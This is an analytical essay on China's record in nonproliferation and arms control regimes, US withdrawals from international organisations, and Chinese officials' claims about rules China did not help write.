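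In the mid-1990s, after China had joined the IAEA and the NPT, a Chinese company sold Pakistan ring magnets for a site without safeguards. Ring magnets are parts for the centrifuges that enrich uranium. The United States threatened sanctions, and in May 1996 China promised not to assist such sites in any country. *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies* (Gill and Medeiros, 2000) reports that the Clinton administration thought China had kept this promise.

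China went further over Iran than the NPT required. It dropped the sale of two power reactors in 1995, and in 1997 it cancelled a plant that would have made uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich. The IAEA had then found no breach by Iran, so the treaty allowed both deals. China gave them up because Washington asked, and in return Washington activated a dormant agreement on nuclear cooperation. Chinese officials told Gill and Medeiros that their leaders mainly wanted better relations with the United States, since China could already buy reactors from France, Russia and Canada. Beijing called the reactor sale "suspended", although Washington said it had ended.

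The main dispute since then concerns Pakistan's Chashma power station. In 2004 China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose guidelines forbid reactor sales to states without safeguards on all their nuclear sites. According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States accepts only the first two of the five Chinese reactors there, because China signed the contracts for those two before it joined. China argues that its earlier cooperation with Pakistan covers the later ones too.

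China's duties at home are light. It lists civil sites under a voluntary agreement, and the IAEA chooses which to inspect. According to the Nautilus Institute's *Arms Control and Disarmament*, China also signed an additional protocol in December 1998, agreeing to report its nuclear cooperation with states that have no nuclear weapons. But it was free to stop reporting its civil plutonium stock to the IAEA, and did so after 2017.

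The duty to pursue disarmament has not restrained China either. American estimates put its arsenal at just over 200 warheads in 2020 and more than 600 in 2024. *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* (Liang, 2026) reports an American allegation that China has put missiles in a third of the silos at its new bases, while Beijing says it keeps its forces "at the minimum level required for national security". The treaty sets no numerical limit, so neither side can prove a breach. The United States and the Soviet Union, which wrote most of the treaty, also expanded their arsenals for years after signing it.

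### Missile exports

The Group of Seven created the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in 1987. Members agree to follow common guidelines, which at first restricted exports of missiles able to carry 500 kg at least 300 km, and of the parts and equipment to make them. The regime is not a treaty, and it has no verification provisions, as the U.S. Department of State's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) notes.

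In 1991 and 1992 China pledged to follow the guidelines in return for the United States lifting sanctions. Gill and Medeiros think the pressure stopped China from selling Iran complete M-9 and M-11 missiles. But China had accepted only the 1987 guidelines, not the annex that lists the controlled parts. It could therefore help Iran with a missile with a 180 km range and claim to be within the rules, though the same production equipment and advice could also serve longer-range missiles.

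China published its own list of controlled missile technology in 2002 and applied to join the MTCR in 2004. The members, who decide by consensus, did not admit it. American officials pointed to continuing sales by Chinese companies. India, also not a founding member, joined in 2016 with American support.

Exclusion cannot be the main cause of China's poor record, because the disputed exports began long before 2004. They have continued since. The 2020 American compliance report said China "continued to supply MTCR-controlled items" to worrying programmes, according to The Washington Times (2020). Between June 2023 and May 2025, the United States announced at least eight rounds of sanctions or export restrictions on companies in China, almost all over missile parts for Iran or Pakistan. In April 2026 the State Department said entities in China were Iran's primary source of a range of goods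 for ballistic missiles.

American reports also say the Chinese government itself has stopped transferring complete missile systems. Private firms are harder to control, as the managerial school would point out, and China had thousands of small trading companies by the 1990s. But Vann Van Diepen, a former American official quoted by the Congressional Research Service, argued in 2017 that after twenty years, weak enforcement "becomes a choice". This seems fair, given how closely the state controls its citizens' use of the internet. Membership might have committed China to the full list of parts, but it would not have supplied inspectors.

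### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans a whole class of weapons and has much stronger checks. Members declare their weapons, former weapons plants and relevant chemical factories, and inspectors from the treaty's own organisation in The Hague visit them. Any member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of any place in another member's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the organisation's executive council (31 of 41 members) vote against it within twelve hours.

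China took part in the negotiations and worried that other states might abuse challenge inspections. It still ratified the convention in April 1997, days before the treaty took effect. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says it had received more than 726 inspections by July 2025, or about 26 a year. The government had long treated military secrecy as a form of protection, so admitting this many foreign inspectors was a real change.

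Compliance also suited China. Chemical weapons had little value to a state with nuclear ones. Staying out of the convention would have hurt Chinese industry, because members must restrict trade in certain chemicals with non-members. The convention also obliges Japan to destroy the chemical shells its army abandoned in China before 1945.

The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns* reports that the American government has been unable to conclude whether China meets all its obligations, because of Chinese research on toxins and drugs that could also serve as weapons. A challenge inspection might help settle such doubts, but no member requested one in the convention's first twenty-five years.

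The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 shows what can happen without inspectors. The Soviet Union helped to write it, joined in 1975 and secretly kept a large weapons programme, which President Yeltsin admitted in 1992. China, which had no part in the drafting, joined in 1984. The U.S. Department of State believes China had an offensive programme until at least the late 1980s and finds no evidence that it destroyed what remained. China has never declared such a programme. If the American assessment is right, a founder and a late joiner both broke the ban.

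### The nuclear test ban

The test ban treaty forbids all nuclear explosions. Stations around the world record vibrations in the ground, sound in the air and sea, and radioactive traces in the atmosphere. Once the treaty is in force, members will be able to request an on-site inspection, but at least 30 of the 51 members of its council must vote in favour. Under the chemical weapons convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless the council votes to stop it. China pressed for a high threshold in the test ban, so its presence in the negotiations helped weaken the checks.

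China was a central participant in the CTBT negotiations. Zou Yunhua, a Chinese officer on the delegation, writes in *China and the CTBT Negotiations* that these were the first major multilateral disarmament talks China attended from beginning to end. They ran from January 1994 to August 1996, and China kept testing throughout, exploding six devices between June 1994 and July 1996, about twice its usual rate. According to the Acronym Institute, China did not want the talks to finish before 1996, so that it could keep testing. Gill and Medeiros suspect that it demanded an exception for "peaceful" explosions early on partly to gain time. In June 1996 China announced that one more test would be its last, and it soon gave way on its main objections. It signed the treaty on 24 September, the first day it could.

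China's weapons scientists and armed forces opposed signing. They argued that the country was not ready, since it had carried out 45 tests and the United States more than a thousand. The foreign ministry replied that China's standing as a responsible power was at stake, and the leaders sided with the ministry. Of the five regimes, this is the clearest case of China accepting a limit on weapons it cared about. Still, the sacrifice may have been smaller than it looked, because China probably needed further tests less than foreign experts had assumed. In 1999 it said it had mastered the neutron bomb and the design of small warheads in the 1970s and 1980s.

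The timing suggests that China was already willing to accept the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty before it helped to write it. On 5 October 1993, three months before the talks opened, China promised to work for a treaty by 1996, and Gill and Medeiros infer that its leaders had already decided in principle to sign. Taking part gave China influence over the text.

China's demand that every state capable of testing ratify first has kept the treaty from taking effect. The final text names 44 states that must ratify. India, which had also negotiated from the start, refused to accept its own ratification as a condition and vetoed the draft in Geneva. Other states then took the text to the General Assembly, which approved it by 158 votes to three. The Strategist's *Powerful nuclear norms trump tinkering with treaties* notes that India had offered to let the treaty take effect after any 65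 ratifications, and blames China's stubbornness more than India's. India tested again in 1998 and has never signed the treaty, just as it took full part in the NPT talks and then refused to join.

China has not ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. A Pacific Forum commentary from early in the Obama presidency said Beijing wanted the United States to ratify first, because Washington might otherwise resume testing and enlarge its arsenal. The United States still has not ratified the treaty, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. In 1999, the Chinese diplomat Sha Zukang said China would not test while its legislature considered the treaty, according to The Independent.

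### The alleged test of June 2020

In February 2026 the American government accused China of breaking this promise. It said China carried out a small nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and hid it by "decoupling", setting off the explosion in a large underground cavity so that less of the shock reached the surrounding rock. China called the charge "entirely unfounded" and said the United States wanted an excuse to test again, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast* (2026).

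American officials later released what they called declassified details, but there are reasons for caution. The Tribune's *China shuns any nuclear commitments for itself* notes that the annual compliance reports had never listed the event. The April 2025 edition found no new problems, though it criticized a lack of openness at the Chinese and Russian test sites. The 2020 edition noted that China had withheld data from monitoring stations, but said there were "other, more plausible explanations" than a hidden test. Washington was also calling for a new arms control treaty when it made the accusation, so it had a motive to make China look unreliable.

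The charge remains unproved, but it is not absurd. Small decoupled tests are hard to detect, so the United States ran an experiment with conventional explosives in Nevada in September 2026 to improve its detection methods. An inspection of the Chinese site might have settled the matter, but inspections cannot begin until the treaty is in force, which both countries have helped to prevent by not ratifying it.

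### Pressure, security or socialisation?

American pressure best explains the changes in China's exports. In *Reluctant Restraint*, Medeiros argues that American diplomacy played a large and lasting role in both China's actions and its gradual recognition that proliferation was dangerous. The sequence of events Gill and Medeiros describe supports this.

| American action | Chinese promise | What followed |
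|---|---|---|
| Froze easing of technology sales, 1987 | No more Silkworm anti-ship missiles for Iran | China helped Iran to build its own version |
| Sanctions over missile exports, 1991 | To follow the 1987 missile guidelines | No complete M-9 or M-11 missiles for Iran, but help with production |
| Threat of sanctions, 1996 | No aid to nuclear sites without safeguards | Washington judged that China complied |
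| Offer of nuclear cooperation, 1997 | No new nuclear projects with Iran | China cancelled the uranium plant |

Each time, China gave up a specific sale, and it often interpreted its promise more narrowly later, as a state would if it complied mainly to satisfy one powerful partner. Pressure worked better on nuclear projects, which were few and easy to monitor, than on missile parts.

Security needs explain China's policy on its own weapons better than its policy on exports. They fit its acceptance of the chemical weapons ban, its hurry to finish testing before it signed the nuclear test ban in September 1996, and its refusal to ratify before the United States. They also help explain why China would keep a moratorium without ratifying. If it openly resumed testing, others would probably follow, and the United States has far more data and equipment for making use of new tests.

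Johnston thinks security alone cannot explain China's conduct on the test ban. In his account, Chinese diplomats looked for compromises because they wanted to avoid condemnation and keep China's image as a responsible power, a process he calls social influence. Criticism from developing countries mattered especially because China claimed to speak for them. When China announced its testing moratorium, it mentioned the appeals of states without nuclear weapons.

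Reputation is hard to separate from material pressure, though. In a review of Johnston's book, the political scientist David Ambrosetti objected that powerful states may help produce the disapproval that seems to come from everyone. Japan, for example, froze its grants to China over the tests. After China signed, the two countries began negotiating loans worth about $5.3 billion. Disapproval also had limited effect. China accepted tighter rules on the design of landmines in 1996, but a year later it refused to join the Ottawa Convention, which banned anti-personnel mines.

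Institutions did change who influenced policy in Beijing. In 1980 China joined the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva forum that negotiated the chemical and test-ban treaties. Johnston found that the work there led the foreign ministry to build up a group of arms control specialists, who copied other delegations' procedures and eventually led the coordination of Chinese policy. The ministry gave them their own department in 1997. On the test ban, diplomats prevailed over the armed forces, unlike the civilian space engineers who could not stop the 2007 anti-satellite test. But according to Gill and Medeiros, the diplomats won by appealing to China's national interest, not to loyalty to the treaty. They had also gained their expertise in a forum that China joined late.

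## Do founding powers stay when a regime turns against them?

China has rarely had to decide whether to stay in a regime that turned against it, but the United States often has. It helped found most of the large international organisations created after 1945 and has since lost votes, rulings and influence in several of them.

### Treaties the United States wrote but did not join

In 1919 President Woodrow Wilson chaired the commission that drafted the Covenant of the League of Nations, but the Senate rejected the peace treaty that contained it. In the final vote in March 1920, 49 senators supported the treaty with reservations attached and 35 opposed it, which left it seven votes short of the two-thirds it needed. Many senators disliked the pledge to defend other members' territory. Wilson had taken no senators to the talks in Paris, and he told his supporters to vote against the reservations.

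The League also allows a rough comparison between a founder and a late joiner. Japan was an original member of the League and Germany joined in 1926, and both had permanent seats on its council. In 1933 both announced that they were leaving, Japan because the League had condemned its conquest of Manchuria and Germany because Hitler wanted to rearm.

Conversely, a state can follow much of a treaty it never joined, as the United States does with the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which covers shipping, coastal waters and the seabed. The United States helped negotiate the convention and got most of what it wanted on shipping. But the text also treated the deep seabed as a "common heritage", an idea that contributed to the failure of the Moon Agreement, and set up an international authority to control mining there. President Reagan refused to sign. In March 1983 he announced that the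 United States would still follow the rules on traditional uses of the oceans, such as navigation. American governments have since treated those rules as customary law, which can bind states that have not joined a treaty.

In 1994 other governments rewrote the mining rules, largely to meet American objections. They reserved a seat on the mining authority's council for the state with the largest economy when the convention took effect, which was the United States. The full Senate has never voted on the convention, so the United States has never taken the seat.

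Favorable terms explain American conduct at sea more simply than an ownership effect does. The United States obeys the clauses it won, such as rights of navigation, which suit the country with the most powerful navy. It cites those rights when it sails through waters that China claims. It resists the mining rules, where it did not get the terms it wanted. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for mining the international seabed under a 1980 American law.

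### The test ban in Washington and Moscow

President Clinton signed the nuclear test ban treaty on the day it opened for signature in September 1996, and Russia signed the same day. In October 1999 the US Senate voted 51 to 48 against the treaty, which needed 67 votes for approval. Opponents argued that small explosions might escape detection and that the United States might one day need to test its ageing warheads. Russia ratified the treaty in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in November 2023. President Putin presented this as matching the American position, and his government said it would not test unless the United States did.

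Two states that had negotiated the treaty from the start therefore ended at the same early step of buy-in, with a signature but no ratification in force. In the United States, the president's opponents had the votes to block ratification. Russia's parliament approved ratification and later revoked it, both times as the president wished. The reversal came during a war in which the West was arming Ukraine.

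Neither government has openly tested since. But the last Soviet test was in 1990 and the last American one in 1992, before the negotiations began, so their role in writing the treaty cannot be why they stopped.

### UNESCO, the WHO and the trade judges

The United States was a founding member of UNESCO, the UN's educational, scientific and cultural agency. It gave notice to leave in 1983, returned in 2003, left again in 2018 and returned in 2023. A third departure takes effect at the end of December 2026, according to UN News' *UN laments US withdrawal from its educational and cultural agency* (2025).

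Some of the American complaints concern votes that Washington lost. In 2011 UNESCO's members admitted Palestine by 107 votes to 14, over American objections, and American law then required the government to stop paying its UNESCO dues. South Asian Herald's *United States to withdraw from UNESCO by end of 2026* reports that the State Department cited Palestine's membership again when it announced the latest exit. The returns also had political motives. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) attributes the first return partly to the search for support over Iraq, and the second partly to a wish not to leave UNESCO to China's influence.

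The constitution of the World Health Organization (WHO) has no withdrawal clause. When Congress approved membership in 1948, it reserved the right of the United States, a founding member, to leave on one year's notice. President Trump gave notice in July 2020, but President Biden cancelled it before the year was up. Trump gave notice again in January 2025. *US to Officially Withdraw from WHO in 2026 After Trump's Decision* (Ahmad, 2025) reported that the exit would follow in January 2026, which it did.

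The United States stayed in the World Trade Organization (WTO) but disabled part of it. In the talks that created the WTO, American negotiators had pushed for binding rulings, because under GATT a government that lost a case could block the result. The new system included a seven-judge Appellate Body, which later ruled repeatedly against American import duties. Members appoint judges by consensus, so one member can prevent an appointment. The Obama administration blocked a judge's reappointment in 2016, and the Trump administration then blocked every appointment. By December 2019 the body had fewer than the three judges needed to hear a new appeal.

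The Biden administration continued to block appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body. The body now has no judges, so a government that loses at the first stage can keep the ruling from taking effect by appealing. This has done more damage than many formal withdrawals, but it would not appear on a list of them.

### The order to leave sixty-six bodies

On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered the government to withdraw from 35 organisations outside the UN and 31 within it. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026) cites American interests, security, prosperity and sovereignty as the reasons. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), is a smaller break than those numbers suggest. For the UN bodies, "withdrawal" means ending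 participation or funding as far as the law allows. Verfassungsblog points out that most of the names on the list are not organisations or treaties. For instance, the United States cannot resign from the UN University because no state is a member of it.

On a generous count, twelve of the sixty-six organisations the United States is leaving deal with a technology or infrastructure. Six concern energy and three concern cyber or digital threats. The others are a forum of highway laboratories, a science centre in Ukraine and the UN's register of arms transfers. None of the twelve allocates radio frequencies or inspects nuclear sites. CSIS's *Opting Out* reports that the United States is staying in the bodies that do such work, including the IAEA, the ITU and the organisations for shipping and civil aviation. PBS's *U.S. will leave 66 international organizations* reports that officials want more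 influence in standard-setting bodies where the country competes with China.

The United States helped found several of the bodies it is leaving. *Statement by the Director-General, Ms Jan Beagle, on United States' membership* (2026) calls it a founding member of the International Development Law Organization. Just Security describes it as a founding member of the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that promotes rights on the internet, and Lawfare reports that it chaired the coalition as recently as 2023. The head of the UN's 1992 climate convention, quoted in UN Climate Change's *Step back from climate cooperation will hurt U.S. economy* (2026), said the United States was "instrumental in creating" the convention. Carbon Brief's *What Trump's US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean* adds that the United States was the first industrialised country to ratify the convention and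 the first country to announce that it would leave.

But the list also includes bodies that the United States joined late. It joined ICCROM, which works to preserve cultural heritage, in 1971, twelve years after the organization was founded (The Art Newspaper, 2026). In September 2026 it gave notice that it was leaving GRECO, a European anti-corruption group that was not on the list. It had joined GRECO in 2000, a year after others set it up. *US withdraws from European anti-corruption panel* (Lee, 2026) reports that only Russia and Belarus had left GRECO before.

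Many of the exits have been slow to take effect because a president's order does not end membership of a treaty. The IAI, a research institute for the Americas that is on the list, reminded its members that a state must give six months' written notice to withdraw (IAI, 2026).

| Body | On the January list? | American part in the founding | State of the exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO | No | Founding member | Took effect January 2026 |
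| Paris Agreement on climate | No | Helped negotiate it | Took effect 27 January 2026 |
| Tropical timber agreement | Yes | Party when the 2006 text took effect | Notice in July, exit date 21 October 2026 |
| UNESCO | No | Founding member | Exit date 31 December 2026 |
| UN climate convention | Yes | Helped negotiate it | Exit date 27 February 2027 |
| Renewable energy agency (IRENA) | Yes | Original member | None recorded by 8 July 2026 |

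The timber dates come from the *International Tropical Timber Agreement, 2006* entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, and the climate convention dates come from United Nations (2026). For IRENA, the source is the German Federal Foreign Office's *Statute of the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA)*, which treats every state that signed and ratified it as an original member. The United States therefore qualifies, although it signed five months after the founding conference. Of the three bodies in the table, only the timber agreement had an exit date that had passed by early December 2026.

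### Three causes of exit

A founder may leave because its government changes, because it loses control over the rules, or because complying becomes more burdensome. If a change of government is the cause, the state should rejoin when the other party wins. If loss of control is the cause, the dispute should start with a vote or ruling and continue under later governments. If the growing burden is the cause, it should follow a change in technology or trade, and the state should stay if the other members agree to reduce it.

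The Paris Agreement is the clearest case of a founding power leaving after a change of government. The United States joined under Obama, left in November 2020 under Trump, rejoined in February 2021 under Biden and left again under Trump (21st Century Chronicle; United Nations, *Paris Agreement*, 2025). No other country has left the agreement (Schonhardt, *So long, Paris*, 2026). The United States' role in writing the agreement was the same throughout. However, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found no consistent link across countries between populist or nationalist governments and withdrawal.

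They put more weight on control. States are more likely to leave when their preferred policies have moved away from those of other members. States are also more likely to leave when their relative power is falling, because they expect to have less bargaining power later. A rising state can wait. If so, China's growing power may partly explain why it tends to stay in regimes, whether or not it founded them.

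The case of the trade judges fits this explanation, since presidents of both parties blocked their appointment. A short dispute at the IAEA fits it too. In September 1982 the agency's General Conference rejected Israel's credentials, and the United States, which had led the effort to create the agency, walked out and suspended its participation. It returned early in 1983, after being assured that Israel was still a full member.

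Rising costs best explain the United States' dispute with the Universal Postal Union, which it helped found in 1874 to coordinate international mail. The union's fees let Chinese sellers send small parcels to American customers very cheaply, and online shopping made this much more expensive for the United States. In 2018 Trump gave notice that the country would leave. The following year the members agreed to let the United States set its own fees, and it cancelled the notice.

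The US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty had overlapping causes. The United States had written the treaty with the Soviet Union and kept to it for thirty years, but left in June 2002 to build defences against missiles from states such as North Korea. Missile defence had come to seem more useful, which made the treaty's limits a greater drawback. There was also a new president, whose predecessor had put off deciding whether to deploy missile defences.

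### Did founding status slow any exit?

There is little sign that founding membership delayed withdrawals. The delays came mostly from notice periods, which apply to founders and late joiners alike. At the WHO, a year's notice gave Biden time to cancel the first US withdrawal, but only because an election fell within that year. The notice period did not prevent the second withdrawal.

A founder's privileges may do more to keep it in a regime. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas observe that the United States is staying in the UN, where it has a Security Council veto, and the World Bank, where it has the most votes and great influence over the choice of president. It has no such power in UNESCO, which it is leaving. But the UN and the World Bank are also more useful to the United States than most of the bodies it is leaving, and that may be why it stays. Even if a veto does keep a founder in, this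 doesn't show that the founder would stay without one.

A state's status as a founder seems to matter more to the organisation it leaves than to the state itself. Withdrawals do not usually end an organisation, but the departure of founding members makes that more likely, according to *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024).

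### Counting the years of staying

A defender of the claim about founders can reply that people remember exits and forget decades of routine compliance. The data offer some support for this. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas counted 387 withdrawals by all countries between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year. About 90 percent of threats to leave did not lead to withdrawal, and about half of the states that left came back. The United States belongs to roughly 90 formal intergovernmental organisations, and only a handful are on the January list.

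The money involved is small too. US spending on the bodies on the January list is less than 3 percent of the country's 2023 contributions to international organisations, according to an estimate in Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Selective Exit From Global Groups Is Tamer Than Feared* (2026).

A country can remain a member while its commitment declines, though. According to the Center for Global Development, the administration asked Congress for about $1 billion in core funding for 25 organisations in the 2026 financial year, with more possibly to follow. The 2024 budget was $4 billion for 74 organisations. Also, much of the routine compliance is with coordination regimes, such as those for radio and aviation, which late joiners obey too.

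A fair comparison of founders and late joiners would use exits per year of membership rather than total exits. Suppose that founders have left organisations 60 times in a combined 6,000 years of membership, and late joiners 40 times in 2,000 years. Founders have more exits in total, but they left once per hundred years of membership, half the rate of late joiners. The comparison should also be between states of similar power in the same organisation, since founders may have chosen more useful organisations.

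A measure of whether founding powers stay when a regime turns against them would need to record refusals to ratify, unpaid dues and blocked judges, which a list of withdrawals omits. It would also need to give more weight to the years in which a member had lost something important and could have left. For the United States, those years are a small part of the total, and in them it has often left, threatened to leave or stopped the regime from working.

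## What do Chinese officials say about rules China did not help write?

Chinese officials have used the American withdrawals to present China as the more loyal founder. China's State Council Information Office complained in its 2026 white paper, *More Just and Equitable Global Governance*, that "a certain major power" had left international organisations, cut off funds to others and paralysed the WTO's dispute settlement system. It also described China as a founding member of the UN and the first state to sign its Charter.

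It was the Republic of China that signed the UN Charter first, though its delegation in San Francisco included one Communist, Dong Biwu. Beijing does not reject the Charter for this reason. In the white paper, the government argues that today's conflicts arise because states fail to follow the Charter, not because it is outdated.

On newer rules, the government comes closer to Zhou Enlai's complaint of 1960. In the white paper, it says it wants all countries to take part equally, because "only in this way can the resulting rules and decisions receive extensive recognition". This is a weaker claim than Zhou's, since it is only a prediction that rules made by a few states will lack general support.

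The official English translation can also make the demand sound more exact than it is. The government's slogan for global governance, 共商共建共享, literally means "discuss together, build together, share together", but the official translation is "extensive consultation, joint contribution, and shared benefits". The first phrase covers discussion but not voting, so the slogan is compatible with bodies in which China has a veto.

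### Condition, cover or bargaining claim?

When officials complain that China did not help write a rule, they might mean it literally, as a condition of China's consent. China would then refuse rules that others wrote even when the contents suited it. The complaint might instead be a more respectable way to object to a rule's contents. Officials would then raise it mainly about rules they dislike, and would keep raising it after China gained a role in drafting. Or it might be a bargaining claim for seats and votes, which officials would drop once China had them.

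| Date | Subject | Lack of participation given as a reason? | Other objection | What China did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 1972 | International Court of Justice | No | Judges would be prejudiced | Had a judge elected in 1984 |
| August 1993 | Missile export guidelines | No | New American sanctions | Renewed its pledge in 1994 |
| July 2016 | Law of the sea ruling | No | The tribunal had no jurisdiction | Rejected the ruling but stayed in the convention |
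| March 2017 | Internet names and addresses | Yes | "Cyber hegemony" | Kept using the common root |
| October 2021 | Rules for cyberspace | Yes | Access to data abroad without permission | Helped negotiate the UN cybercrime convention and signed it |
| October 2023 | AI | Yes | Limits on technology exports | Proposed WAICO in 2025 |
| October 2024 | Counter Ransomware Initiative | Yes | False American accusations of hacking | Continued to back UN norms |
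| November 2024 | Missile and other export control groups | Yes | Interference with peaceful trade | Stayed in contact with the groups |
| June 2026 | UN Charter | No | None | Pays over 20 percent of the UN's regular budget |
| June 2026 | Outer Space Treaty | No | None | Has been a party since 1983 |
| June 2026 | IMF and World Bank | Yes | Others have delayed reform | Remains a member and asks for a new division of shares |

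### Rules that China accepted anyway

The space treaties are a counterexample to the strict claim that China will not accept rules it had no part in writing. In the 2026 white paper, the government says it is "firmly upholding" the order based on the Outer Space Treaty, which a committee negotiated without China. It asks instead for a part in writing the next rules. In *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), another white paper from the State Council Information Office, it took credit for helping to set up UN expert groups on space weapons in 2017 and 2022, according to the text in China Daily.

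China also accepted the WTO's rules, and on worse terms than the founders had. Cohen (2019), in *Law and Power in China's International Relations*, calls the conditions of its entry "extraordinarily demanding". China rewrote many of its laws to meet them and has since taken part in the dispute system, winning some cases and losing others. Cohen adds that it has not kept some important commitments. Still, China spent fifteen years asking to join, which suggests that it does not insist on helping to write rules before it accepts them.

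China's policy on technical standards is similar. By 2019 it had converted only 24 percent of international standards into national ones, according to *Carbon neutrality plan + Standard setting + Tech upgrades in IoT industry* by MERICS, a German research institute on China. MERICS took the 2021 target of 85 percent as a sign that Beijing wanted to avoid a separate system of standards that would hurt Chinese firms abroad.

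Chinese officials' language about the missile regime changed with China's prospects. In August 1993, Vice Foreign Minister Liu Huaqiu told the American ambassador that China's pledge to follow the regime's guidelines had been "predicated on U.S. removal of its sanctions", according to the Indian news agency PTI. The United States had just imposed new sanctions, and Liu's stated complaint was that this broke the bargain, not that the Group of Seven had written the guidelines.

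By June 2004, China wanted to join the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR). Rediff's *China ready to join MTCR to control missile proliferation* (2004) reported a foreign ministry spokesman as saying that the regime's chairman had promised "positive consideration". The members turned China down that October, according to Arms Control Today's *Missile Regime Puts Off China*, but China kept the rules it had copied. In *The Missile Technology Control Regime* (2011), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said it had "borrowed" the regime's guidelines and annex for its own export controls.

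China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs noted in *China and Multilateral Export Control Mechanisms* (2010) that China had formally applied to join the missile regime. The November 2024 version of that page left out the application, which the regime's members had turned down. It said that all countries, especially developing ones, should be guaranteed a right to take part in making export control rules, a principle that suits China as a country outside the regime.

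### A rule that China helped to write

Taking part in drafting rules did not guarantee acceptance either. The People's Republic attended the UN conference that wrote the Law of the Sea convention, and ratified the convention in 1996. In 2013 the Philippines brought a case against China under the convention's procedure for settling disputes. The tribunal ruled in July 2016 that China had no legal basis for claiming historic rights to resources across much of the South China Sea. China's foreign ministry declared the ruling "null and void" and said it had "no binding force", nearly the words Zhou used in 1960.

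In this case China had taken part in the drafting. The ministry argued that the dispute was about sovereignty over land, which the convention does not cover, and that the Philippines had gone to arbitration without China's agreement. Cohen points out that Beijing accepts outside rulings on trade but rejects them on territory. The subject of the dispute therefore explains China's conduct better than whether it helped write the rules.

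### Chinese scholars on the Budapest Convention

The Budapest Convention on cybercrime is the best reason to take literally China's complaint that it did not help write the rules. *Towards a UN-Centric Cybercrime Treaty* (Zhang and Creemers, 2024) reviews what Chinese scholars have written about the convention. Most think it reflects developing countries' interests poorly because a few Western states negotiated it. Yet many also admire it as law. One credits it with 先进立法水平, literally an "advanced level of legislation", which Zhang and Creemers translate more warmly as "a preeminent quality of legislation". Some say it has been instructive for China's own cybercrime laws. If China learned from the treaty but will not join it, China probably objects to something besides the contents.

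Zhang and Creemers think that China mainly wants states to make such rules at the UN. Lu, a scholar they cite, warned in 2018 that letting a regional treaty take the UN's place would set a precedent. Zhang and Creemers call China's objections to particular provisions secondary, since the provisions don't bind a state outside the convention. That step in the argument is weak, because the provisions may be why China stayed outside.

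In *China's Positions on International Rules-making in Cyberspace* (2021), the foreign ministry called for new legal instruments based on the "broad participation of all States". It also said that no state should obtain data held in another "through companies or individuals without other States' permission". Article 32(b) of the Budapest Convention allows something very close to what the ministry opposed. China thus objected both to who wrote the rules and to their contents, and either objection might have been enough to keep it from joining.

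The convention's entry procedure may have added to the first complaint. An outside state must express its interest and then wait for the existing parties to agree to invite it, according to the Council of Europe's *Benefits of acceding*. A great power might find this humiliating, although China accepted that it needed others' approval when it applied to the WTO and the missile regime.

Foreign critics focus more on the content of the rules. In *Back to the territorial state*, Sukumar and Basu (2024) argue that China's and Russia's proposals in the UN cybercrime talks would have helped governments block Western cyber operations and control companies and campaign groups. In their view, the two states used a treaty on crime to pursue a much larger change in who governs cyberspace.

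There is a good case that China had substantive aims, but this does not show that its participation was only a cover for them. Several of the Chinese and Russian proposals failed, and China still signed the final text, though signing required little and China has not ratified it. China may have valued the UN both for the chance to participate and for its substantive aims, since a forum where every government has a vote is likely to be more favorable to state control than one founded by Western democracies.

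### A complaint that outlasted its cause

China's complaints about how internet names and addresses are managed are the strongest evidence for the "cover" reading. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said in its 2017 cyberspace strategy that the system for managing basic internet resources "hardly reflects the desires and interests of the majority of countries". CircleID's *China Releases Strategy on Cyberspace Cooperation* (2017) reported that the ministry asked for states to take part "on an equal footing". But the US government had given up its contract with ICANN five months earlier, and Chinese participants had helped to design the new arrangement. In 2021 the ministry was still calling the system "imbalanced and unjust".

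In July 2026, the ministry said in *China's Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* that state governance "should not be replaced by private sector governance". More Chinese participation in ICANN would not remove this objection, because Beijing thinks a private company is the wrong kind of body to be in charge. Officials say so fairly openly, so "cover" may be too harsh a word.

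China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2024) published a speech in which an official complained that the states behind the Counter Ransomware Initiative, begun in 2021, had "deliberately excluded certain countries including China". The newsletter Geopolitechs identifies him as Wang Lei, the ministry's coordinator for cyber affairs. Wang then dismissed Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that Washington links to the Chinese state, as American misinformation. China was indeed excluded, but complaining about it also let Wang avoid the question of why other governments might not want China in a group that fights hackers.

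Brookings (2021) compared Chinese officials' remarks to domestic audiences with their remarks to foreigners. In 2019 Chen Zhaoxiong, a vice minister of industry, told executives that China needed to "seize the commanding heights of technological competition". The next year, foreign ministry spokespeople defended Huawei by appealing to free trade and fair competition. The contrast suggests that appeals to fairness can hide ambition, but neither remark was about who should write the rules, and most governments talk differently to their own industries.

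### Seats and votes

Some of the complaints are requests for power. In the 2026 white paper, the government asks the IMF to realign its quotas and the World Bank to review its shareholdings, both of which affect voting power. It does not threaten to leave either institution. It also wants more Security Council seats for developing countries, with priority for Africa. That passage does not mention India's bid for a permanent seat or any limit on China's veto.

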